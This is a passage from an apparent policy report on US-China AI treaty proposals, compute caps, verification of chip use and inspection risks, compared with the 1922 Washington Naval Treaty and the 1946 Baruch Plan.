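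In June 2026 the European Commission also chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build a single open model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages (Pala 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). The prize is up to 2.5 percent of the computing capacity of Europe's shared public supercomputers for one year, according to AI Central's *Sovereign Compute*.

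The largest sums are for buildings and chips. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres where companies, universities and public bodies could train AI models. Avcioglu (2026), in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Bids were due by 12 November, with decisions in early 2027. The centres should open within 18 months of the contracts, probably in the second half of 2028.

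Much of that public money is still uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, puts the amount committed at about €1 billion. That equals the EU's maximum contribution in the first of two phases, which ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports as €100 million for each of four smaller projects and €200 million for each of three larger ones. In the second phase, the EU would contribute up to another €4 billion. Member states would match the EU's contributions in both phases.

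The gigafactories would give European developers more computing power, but they would not bring those developers into one project or limit what anyone else builds. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, so Europe's alternative to an American-led project would still run on American chips.

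## Proposals for treaties that limit AI development now

Governments could also agree to limit AI without developing it jointly. The most detailed plan is a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks building superintelligence with present methods would likely cause human extinction. An alternative is a conditional treaty, which the United States and China would sign now but which would halt development only if tests suggested that a model was too dangerous. Either treaty would bind both countries before one of them had a decisive lead, and would need inspectors who could determine who was training which models.

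### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits would be on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. At first, the two countries would be the only members of the coalition's Executive Council, which would act by consensus, so each could veto any decision. A technical body would coordinate inspections and could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency.

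| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10²² operations | Requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who allow only methods on an approved list |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free of approval and monitoring |
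| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s | Legal only in a declared facility open to inspection |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations, which MAGIC also suggested in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many. Under the proposal, people could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, and they think setting it too high could be fatal.

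The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. A cluster of sixteen H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters above that size and move them into declared facilities. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely.

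Better training methods can produce more capable AI with the same amount of computation, so a cap on computation alone would not stop progress. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. It leaves research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, alone. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to track, but acknowledge that a handful of people with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach unnoticed.

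Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It seems very unlikely that either superpower would comply, so the more realistic penalty for leaving is that the other would start racing again or attack. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries could instead install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres.

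Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Under the cap, American developers could use most of their extra compute only to run models. Members would also approve sales of AI chips to one another by default, which would largely end American controls on chip exports to China, though sales of chipmaking equipment would still need the consent of both countries. China would gain a concession that it might otherwise have to bargain for, and the United States would get a halt to Chinese frontier training and the right to verify it.

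Whether that is a good trade for Washington depends on how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the agreement. They also say the political will for it does not exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop.

For that reason they sketch a path of smaller steps, which they call hypothetical. The two presidents would first issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then provide confidential annual reports on important systems and advance notice of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them before the full agreement took effect. The steps have no dates, and if they took several years, the treaty would face the problem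 that leads Scher and colleagues to want it soon.

### Why limits become harder to enforce

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. A model that takes C₀ operations today would take

C₀ / 3ᵗ

operations after t years. Suppose a model needs 10²⁴ operations now, or two years of work on 16 H100s. After four years of progress it would need about 1.2 × 10²² operations, which the same chips could perform in nine days. At IFP's tenfold rate, it would take only two years for the job to shrink to a week.

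Smaller jobs are easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. At the threefold rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in four years and 14 in six, which is too few for the draft's registration rule to cover. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold. A research ban could slow later progress, but people would keep the knowledge they had gained before it took effect.

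Delay also makes inspectors' job harder. It is easier to check that nobody is training a large new model than to check that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work, such as designing its successor. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were probably not capable enough for this to matter much. A year later Amodei claimed that recursive self-improvement was starting, which suggests that limits on training may soon not be enough. Governments may also build secret data centres once they see AI's military value, though Scher and colleagues doubted that large ones existed yet.

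This argument for haste is strongest if the dangerous level of capability is close. The most advanced models will probably still need huge clusters in five years, so a later treaty could restrict them, but it couldn't contain capabilities that had become cheap to develop by then. If those capabilities turned out to be harmless, the world would have lost little by waiting. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so governments can't know how long they can safely wait.

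### A treaty that waits for a warning

A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post urged Trump and Xi to sign a treaty that would restrict AI only if models came too close to threatening the world. The article claims that this solves "the timing problem", since nobody knows whether dangerous AI is three years away or ten. The treaty would also replace American chip controls with rules that applied equally to both countries.

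Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a fuller version in which some duties begin immediately. Developers of any model above a compute threshold would have to accept tests during training and audits of their security and management. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold, and earlier proposals for it range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. Governments would have to make a developer pause only if the institutes decided that its model posed an unacceptable risk.

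A sceptical government can expect to give up less under a conditional treaty than under an immediate ban. Officials who see a one in ten chance that the tests will ever require a halt would expect to lose about a tenth as much as they would from a certain halt. More worried officials get a way to halt development that they could not obtain otherwise, so the two groups can sign the same treaty without agreeing about the danger.

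Governments must agree on the tests, which is difficult because testing is still an immature science, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score considerably, and no one can list every dangerous ability in advance. Britain's AI safety institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that failing a test is better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than passing is that it has one. A model that can't answer questions about biology probably can't help a novice make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may not be able to either. A government that wanted to continue development could therefore dispute almost any alarming result.

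Scholefield and colleagues would require developers to convince the institutes that a model is acceptably safe. But developers don't have strong methods for proving safety, so the treaty might halt development as soon as it took effect, or never, depending on how strict the institutes were.

It also matters whose institute decides, because tests that require access to a model's inner workings may have to take place in the country that built it. Each government would then depend on the other's verdict. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official institute, although five Chinese organisations did similar work. An American institute might have to stop an American company just before a breakthrough. The leading country would probably reach the danger level first, and the follower could catch up while the leader waited. If the leader expected the breakthrough to be decisive, it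 would have the power and the motive to break the deal. MIRI's cap reduces this temptation by stopping both countries earlier, and inspectors can count operations before training begins.

### What inspectors can check

Some ways of checking on AI development need only existing records and satellites, while others are still in the laboratory.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
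| Customs, sales and financial records | Who bought chips | Usable now, but smugglers try to avoid leaving records |
| Satellite images, heat and power use | Where large data centres are | Usable now for the largest sites |
| Inspectors on site | Whether declared chips are present and switched on | Possible now if the host country agrees |
| Slow cables between chips | That a cluster can run models but not train them | Possible with 2025 training methods; new methods could defeat it |
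| Repeating a sample of declared work | Whether the owner reported the work honestly | Pilot systems in 2026 |
| Controls inside the chips | What chips are doing, without an inspector present | Two to five years of development, then time to install them |

Scholefield and colleagues also rank records as the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and hardware controls. Records and remote sensing mainly show where the chips are. A limit on training requires inspectors to know what the chips are doing, and for that they need both inspections and hardware controls.

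*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they had to do so very soon, provided they had the political will and cooperated with inspectors. But most of the methods it examines need years of research first. It recommends starting early on several of them, including data centres that both sides trust and chips that can run models but not train them.

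In July 2026, leading figures at AI companies asked Washington to support AI verification tools. Two companies then described their progress in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that monitors network traffic on one rack of Nvidia chips and repeats computations to check them. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes the results, including failures. Both firms would benefit from more spending on verification, and their pilots are tiny compared with the data centres of 100,000 chips or more that a treaty would have to cover.

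Scher and colleagues, citing a 2024 study, estimate that secure controls inside chips would take two to five years to develop. They saw little progress in the year after the study appeared. They hope engineers could then refit existing chips in another one to two years, if governments already knew where the chips were. The whole process would take three to seven years. Less secure controls might be ready within months.

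A treaty could start before good verification tools exist. The MIRI draft requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't adequately check, so poor tools would make an early agreement more expensive but not impossible. Companies and customers would bear the cost, and they might then turn against the treaty.

### How inspection can threaten the inspected

Better tools would not remove every obstacle. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often pay for arms races, rather than agree to limits and save the money, because inspections can reveal too much. A state can let inspectors in to prove that it isn't cheating, but a visit to confirm that a base contains no banned weapons may also show how to attack it.

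In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other watches for it. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, an agreement without inspections can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other party detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus from the agreement, which the cheater can lose if exposed. G is the cheater's gain from having the new weapons, compared with having no agreement, and k is the cost of the programme. Success also reveals the cheating, so λ appears on both sides.

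Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 20, G is 60 and k is 2 (figures chosen here for illustration). Cheating is worth 10, and the agreement holds if the chance of detection is at least 37.5 percent. If the new weapons were worth 110, the agreement would hold only if detection were certain, and if they were worth more than 110, no amount of monitoring would be enough. An AI breakthrough that gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage could be worth that much.

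Inspections help by raising τ, but they may also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. If what it learns makes an attack worth more to it than its share of the agreement, it will attack. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal enough to prompt an attack.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars for fear of exposing its military weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. The two sides accepted inspections in the rare cases where the inspections seemed to reveal little beyond whether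 each side was complying.

Other research is less discouraging about the timing of arms control. An article in War on the Rocks argues that states can reach agreements even when relations are tense. In a later book, Vaynman finds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can lead states that had expected deception to risk an agreement with intensive inspections. A change of government, as well as a shift in power, might therefore create a chance for an AI treaty.

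Openness and security conflict in the MIRI draft. Every 90 days, each country would update a register of where its chip clusters were and what they contained. Scher and colleagues see gathering chips together as an advantage, because other countries could disable them more easily if their owner broke the rules. A government that feared attack would see the register as a list of targets. The draft offers some protection by giving inspectors less access to military data centres and by requiring the Executive Council's consensus for surprise inspections. But these concessions would weaken the checks where suspicion was greatest, and the consensus rule would let either superpower block an inspection of its own sites.

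The leading country may worry that an inspector could steal a training method worth months of progress. Technical tools may reduce this risk. Those that Amodo describes are meant to confirm narrow claims, such as that a cluster is not training anything, without revealing the model or its data. The MIRI draft would also restrict large training runs to approved methods, which would leave fewer new secrets to steal.

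A laggard worries more about attack and pressure. Chinese inspectors in Texas might learn valuable techniques, but American inspectors in China might learn how many smuggled chips China has and how it gets them, which Washington could use to tighten its export controls. Software can't solve this problem, because the inspectors are there to count chips. The laggard's fear is also likely to grow with the leader's advantage, since a stronger rival can do more with the same information. A country that gains a large lead before seeking a treaty may therefore find it harder to get the laggard to consent to inspections. It could try to force inspectors in, but a resentful host may reveal little, as Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s showed.

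### Whether a lead could buy time for verification

Advocates of leading first can reasonably reply that if the United States signed a treaty now, it would have to rely on immature verification tools or switch off valuable chips. With a secure lead, it could wait for engineers to finish the tools and then offer China a treaty that both countries could verify. If the tools were late, it could slow down without immediately losing its lead.

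The timetable is a problem for this plan. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but secure controls could take three to seven years to develop and install. The United States could keep racing for most of that period and use its lead only at the end. But if the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall 27-fold in three years and more than 2,000-fold in seven, so inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters, though with better tools.

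Waiting would have some benefits too. Many of today's unmonitored chips would wear out. If manufacturers built controls into nearly every new chip, inspectors could eventually monitor even small clusters remotely. These benefits would be much smaller if governments let a large stock of uncontrolled chips build up first. Tracking chips now would help prevent that.

Washington can begin work on verification without a lead or a treaty, and many of the tools would also be useful for regulating AI at home. But China would have little reason to trust a control that American engineers had designed alone, since it might contain a hidden way to spy on Chinese chips or shut them down. The two countries would have to test the designs together, or at least let each other examine them. So even a government that wanted to postpone the bargaining would have reason to start working on verification with its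 rival now.

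## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

Intelsat's founders bargained over a technology in which the United States was already ahead. In the naval talks of 1921, much of the American lead consisted of half-built ships, which the United States offered to scrap. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the resulting treaty in February 1922. It limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the time) until the end of 1936.

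### A fleet still in the shipyards

In 1916 President Woodrow Wilson signed a law to build what he called "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The programme included ten battleships and six battlecruisers, but five years later American shipyards had finished only one of the sixteen. Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, and Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had to decide what to do with the rest. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) puts the money already spent on the unfinished ships at more than $330 million. Some were over 80 percent complete.

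Britain still had the strongest navy, and Prime Minister David Lloyd George reportedly said he would "pawn his shirt" rather than let the Americans dominate the seas. But British output fell by 9.7 percent in 1921, and newspapers that usually supported the navy were calling for cuts. Lloyd George also feared that the United States would respond to a naval race by demanding repayment of Britain's war debts on harsh terms.

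Japan planned to build eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. Its naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending. Its economy was shrinking, and it hoped for loans from Wall Street. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who had won approval for the ships, complained that the country could not keep up the pace and that he was at his "wit's end".

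The United States could best afford a naval race, but Congress didn't want to pay for one. Senator William Borah proposed a resolution calling for talks with Britain and Japan to cut naval spending, and Congress passed it overwhelmingly. President Harding, who had campaigned for a big navy, then invited the other powers to Washington. A month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist that if those powers refused to agree and it became a race, "then the United States is going to go to it".

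Congress's reluctance might have encouraged Britain and Japan to wait for it to cancel the ships. But if they publicly rejected a reasonable offer, Harding could blame them and ask Congress to finish the programme. Henry Cabot Lodge, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, expected them to do just that. By refusing, they would have risked starting the race they couldn't afford.

### Hughes's opening offer

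On 12 November 1921 Hughes surprised the conference by reading out a detailed plan that named the ships each country should scrap. He also proposed that nobody build new capital ships for ten years. The table combines the tonnages in his proposal with the numbers of ships kept, as The Spectator (1921) reported them.

| | New ships given up | Older ships scrapped | Total tons given up | Capital ships kept |
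|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4, not yet begun | 19 | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7, plus 8 that existed only as plans | 10 | 448,928 | 10 |

Hughes proposed eventual ceilings of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. The United States would give up 45 percent of the total tonnage to be scrapped.

Hughes denied that he had picked a ratio for Japan. In a telegram that November (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*), he wrote that the only alternatives were "competition in production or stopping where we are". He added that the ratio of American to Japanese existing naval strength, counting work done on unfinished ships, was closer to 10 to 5 than 10 to 6.

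Hughes's figure depended on the unfinished ships. The modern ships that Japan would keep came to about 60 percent of the American tonnage. If both countries had completed the new ships on Hughes's list, Japan would have had about 589,000 tons of modern ships, or 53 percent of the American total of about 1,118,000 tons. The American programme therefore strengthened Hughes's position before most of the ships could sail. It also gave Japan a reason to settle, since 60 percent was better than it could expect from a shipbuilding race.

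### Why Japan accepted 60 percent

Japanese naval planners wanted 70 percent of American strength. The negotiators eventually set a ceiling of 525,000 tons for the United States, so 70 percent would have given Japan 367,500 tons instead of 315,000. The difference was one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed, but naval officers on both sides thought it might decide a war, according to Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*.

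Kato, who led the Japanese delegation, told Hughes and the British delegate Arthur Balfour in December that he could not justify 60 percent at home without something in return. Pell quotes the minutes in *Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1936 State Department record. Kato asked the United States not to strengthen its bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered similar restraint on several Japanese islands, including Formosa (now Taiwan).

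Hughes first suggested that either country could build fortifications if it gave notice, but that the other could then cancel the whole naval agreement. He later accepted a freeze on fortifications, excluding Hawaii, as part of a wider Pacific settlement. He believed Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam or the Philippines in peacetime anyway. Without such bases, the American fleet would have had great difficulty operating near Japan early in a war. Japan therefore gained naval dominance in the western Pacific in return for accepting a smaller fleet overall.

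Some in American naval circles were furious. A critic in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) called the quarrel over the ratio "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective. Hughes had made two concessions that were valuable to Japan but easy for him, because Congress was unlikely to fund the bases he gave up and reluctant to finish the ships.

One battleship, the *Mutsu*, caused almost as much trouble as the ratio. Hughes had listed it as unfinished, but Kato said it had steamed 500 miles under its own power and had just entered service. The Japanese public would not accept its destruction. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, the compromise let Japan keep the *Mutsu* and scrap an older ship instead, while the United States completed two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones. The ceilings rose to 525,000 tons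 for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, with 175,000 each for France and Italy.

This dispute suggests that the conference came at a good time. Two of the American ships were already more than 90 percent complete. A year or two later, all three governments might have had several new ships in service that they were unwilling to scrap.

The United States also had a secret codebreaking bureau, led by Herbert Yardley, which read Japan's diplomatic cables and learned the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept. The U.S. Army credits his team with deciphering or translating nearly 5,000 messages, and argues that this put American negotiators in a powerful position. In Fearon's terms, the cables revealed private information about Japan's end of the bargaining range, so Hughes could hold out for 60 percent with less fear that the talks would collapse.

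Ferris is more sceptical. Britain and the United States both wanted 5:5:3 and had strong bargaining positions, and the *New York Times* guessed Japan's limit without access to the cables. Warren, the American ambassador in Tokyo, also learned a good deal by asking. In December he reported, in *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, that Foreign Minister Uchida was willing to yield on the ratio as part of a general Pacific agreement. Uchida had told the emperor's advisers that Britain, the United States and France would stand together and that Japan must not be isolated. The cables probably gave Hughes more confidence, but Japan's reasons for agreeing did not depend on them.

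### Competition in other ships

Hughes had also wanted to limit smaller warships. His plan would have allowed the United States and Britain each 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined and 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan 60 percent of those amounts. The treaty limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers but not of cruisers, destroyers, or submarines. The U.S. State Department's 1929 *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* records the Japanese ambassador's insistence that his country had never accepted a ratio for these ships.

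Britain and Japan went on to build many cruisers and built up to their limits in the restricted classes. The United States could have done the same but chose to save money. Ferris estimates that the actual balance of strength between Britain, the United States and Japan moved from 5:5:3 almost to 5:4:3. On that estimate, Japan had about 75 percent of American naval strength, more than it had asked for in 1921.

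Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to try to extend the limits to smaller ships. Japan wanted 70 percent in these classes, but the main quarrel was between Britain and the United States. Britain would accept equality only at a level of tonnage that Congress would not pay for. The three countries agreed on limits in London in 1930. They also postponed replacing old battleships until 1936 and scrapped nine more, five of them British. Japan had again asked for 70 percent in the smaller classes, and Britain was ready to accept 12 Japanese heavy cruisers to 18 American ones.

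### Why Japan withdrew

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The treaty required two years' notice and could not end before 31 December 1936. Japan left on that date, as soon as it legally could, and the treaty lapsed.

Japan's stated reason for leaving the treaty was the ratio. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, wrote that his government's basic policy was "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Kato had warned in 1921 that a 60 percent ratio would "rankle in the minds of the Japanese people" unless he could justify it. But Japan kept the treaty for more than a decade and signed another in 1930. Resentment therefore explains Japan's objection to the ratio better than the timing of its exit. This single case also can't show whether unequal terms usually shorten an agreement. Statistical studies of peace settlements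 are better suited to that question.

Changes in Japanese politics explain the timing better. In 1921 the government had the delegation, rather than the naval experts, settle the ratio as part of a larger bargain. Kato was an admiral and could defend the result to the navy. By 1934 officers who had opposed the treaty had much more influence. When Japan decided to withdraw, senior naval officers "joyfully" sent the news by wireless to every squadron and base, according to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934).

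Japan's army had also seized Manchuria in 1931, violating a treaty on China signed at the same Washington conference. A government intent on expansion in China had less to gain from good relations with Britain and the United States. Takahashi Korekiyo, who had welcomed the naval treaty as prime minister, was again finance minister and still opposed large increases in military spending. Rebellious soldiers murdered him in February 1936, after Japan had already decided to withdraw from the naval treaty. His death removed one of the last obstacles to an arms race.

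Japan's relative strength at sea had grown largely because the United States had chosen not to build. American industry could still outbuild Japan's, and Takahashi thought his country lacked the economic strength for its imperial ambitions. Japanese officers may have doubted that the Americans would use their advantage. In 1921, half-built ships had made Harding's threat believable. After a decade of restraint, the United States could offer less evidence that it would race if the treaty ended.

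Competition in cruisers is the weakest explanation for the collapse of the treaty system. It caused the Geneva conference to fail, but Britain and the United States, which quarrelled most there, both stayed in the system. For Japan, the smaller ships mattered mainly because each new negotiation revived the argument over whether it should be allowed 60 or 70 percent of American tonnage.

### Unequal power and ships that inspectors could count

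Unequal power helped produce the treaty of 1922 because the weaker naval powers feared an arms race and the leader did not want to pay for one. The treaty saved all three main naval powers money, and Ferris thinks that Japan, the weakest of them, gained the most because it would have fallen much further behind in a race.

The United States has less reason to make a similar offer on AI. Harding's offer saved taxpayers money, but private companies pay for most American AI development and expect to profit from it. Accepting limits would mean giving up those profits, so American leaders would need a stronger motive than saving money, such as fear of an accident.

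The treaty only partly supports the case for gaining a lead before bargaining. Hughes had leverage because Britain and Japan believed that the United States could outbuild them, and he used it before the American ships were finished. The American advantage in chips is a similar kind of potential strength. If China believes that the United States could use it to pull far ahead in AI, the United States may not need to do so before making an offer.

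But a country that is behind and expects to catch up may refuse an agreement that would keep it behind. In The National Interest's view, China did this when it rejected American proposals for nuclear arms control in the years before 2021, and its position resembled Japan's in the 1930s. China may be more confident about AI than Japan was about its navy in 1921, when Japan was short of money and already losing the naval race.

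Verification was also far easier for warships than it is for AI. A battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, and governments could agree on tonnage as a rough measure of its strength. Hughes's plan required each country to report when it began and completed a ship and how much the ship weighed, but did not provide for inspectors. AI capability has no equivalent of tonnage, since a count of chips does not show how anyone is using them.

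Slow construction also protected the other powers, because a country that cheated or withdrew would need years to gain a decisive advantage. Japan designed its *Yamato*-class battleships to surpass American ones and hid their firepower and armour, but they did not join the fleet until the early 1940s. By then every government had long known the treaty was over. In AI, as Aschenbrenner warned, a secret restart might bring a decisive advantage within months.

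Although the negotiators counted battleships accurately, the treaty left out another important weapon, naval aircraft. Hughes proposed no limit on them because builders could easily adapt commercial planes for military use. In December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, and their main targets were battleships.

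## The American atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan, 1945 to 1949

In August 1945 the United States had a finished weapon that no other country could make, whereas in 1921 it had bargained with half-built battleships. It kept its atomic monopoly until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. During that time the United States proposed that an international authority take control of atomic energy and offered to give up its own bombs eventually, but the Soviet Union refused. This is the closest historical case to negotiating from the kind of technological lead that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic recommend.

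### Appeals for an early offer

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to start bargaining before the bomb existed. In 1944 he met Prime Minister Winston Churchill in May and President Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt, in which he predicted an arms race and called for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security". He did not explain how anyone would inspect factories or dispose of weapons. Roosevelt and Churchill kept the project secret from Stalin.

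Roosevelt's science advisers also doubted that secrecy would work for long. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant wrote that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted to share scientific information with all countries and keep only the military and manufacturing details secret.

In *The Franck Report* of June 1945, seven scientists at the University of Chicago made the fullest case against relying on a lead (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They rejected each possible source of a lasting advantage. Soviet physicists already understood the basic science. The Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land, so it probably had uranium. American industry could produce more and better bombs, but these would not protect American cities from a surprise attack. The scientists guessed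 that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the head start and eight to ten to draw level.

The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States could then offer to renounce a weapon it had never used. If it destroyed a Japanese city without warning, the report argued, few governments would trust its wish to abolish such weapons.

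The Franck Report also argued that even if no treaty was possible, a country that wanted the longest possible lead should put off using the bomb, because using it would prove to every government that it worked and so start the race. Arms Control Wonk (2011) reports that Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, found the report unpersuasive. But Oppenheimer's panel recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. At Potsdam in July, President Harry Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual power.

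Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stimson had come to favor an early offer to the Soviet Union. At Potsdam he had questioned whether the United States could safely share the bomb with a police state, but by September he thought that demanding political change in return would only cause resentment. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, warned that Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip". He expected the Soviet Union to learn how to make the bomb in four to twenty years, but he thought the exact date mattered less than whether the country would be a willing partner by then.

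Stimson's memorandum of 11 September proposed that the United States stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. The United States would also lock up its existing bombs if all three countries promised never to use one without the others' consent. The three might share the civilian benefits of atomic energy too. Stimson wanted to make this offer directly to Moscow, after talking to Britain, because he thought the Soviets would not take a proposal from a large international conference seriously. He accepted that they might cheat and get the bomb a little sooner.

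These terms were less generous to the Soviet Union than they look. A freeze in September 1945 would have stopped the Soviet programme before it produced anything, while the American bombs stayed in American storage. Stimson also said nothing about inspection, so Truman could not have known whether Soviet work had stopped, and Stalin would have had only a promise that the American bombs would stay locked up.

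The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, and Truman asked for written opinions. Patterson supported Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. Truman instead consulted Britain and Canada, and in November the three governments proposed a United Nations commission.

### Byrnes and the silent threat

Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to strengthen his position in talks about postwar Europe. He made no serious threat to use it. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not become more accommodating, and the meeting ended without agreement.

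Zaidi and Dafoe report that Byrnes turned to cooperation after he realised that the bomb wasn't helping him. He adopted Bush's plan, under which countries would first share basic science and then admit United Nations inspectors. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Byrnes took a version of this plan to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to create the commission.

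The version for Moscow allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete, which might have required American concessions sooner. Congress was unlikely to accept that. According to a State Department record of a later meeting, Baruch said Senators Connally and Vandenberg were "most emphatic" about proceeding by stages.

### From Acheson-Lilienthal to Baruch

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. The committee gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants first looked for a system of inspection but concluded that inspection alone would fail. Making fuel for a power station and making material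 for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, with the sole right to do dangerous atomic work. The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made material for bombs and do all research on atomic explosives. Inspectors who found anybody else doing such work would know at once that it was illegal. Control was easier because uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. The MAGIC proposal for AI also relies on giving one international body the sole right to do dangerous work.

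The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and could take over the plants on theirs. This would give each country some protection if the agreement collapsed.

Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch kept the proposed authority but made several changes, which he announced in a speech on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counterproposal.

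| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet counterproposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Authority owns all uranium and thorium, and the plants that make bomb material | Authority owns or manages dangerous plants; control of mines varies with local conditions | Countries keep their own materials and plants |
| Inspection | Mainly searches for secret mining and other illegal work | Similar, with guaranteed access for the authority's staff | A United Nations committee oversees compliance; no clear system of inspection at first |
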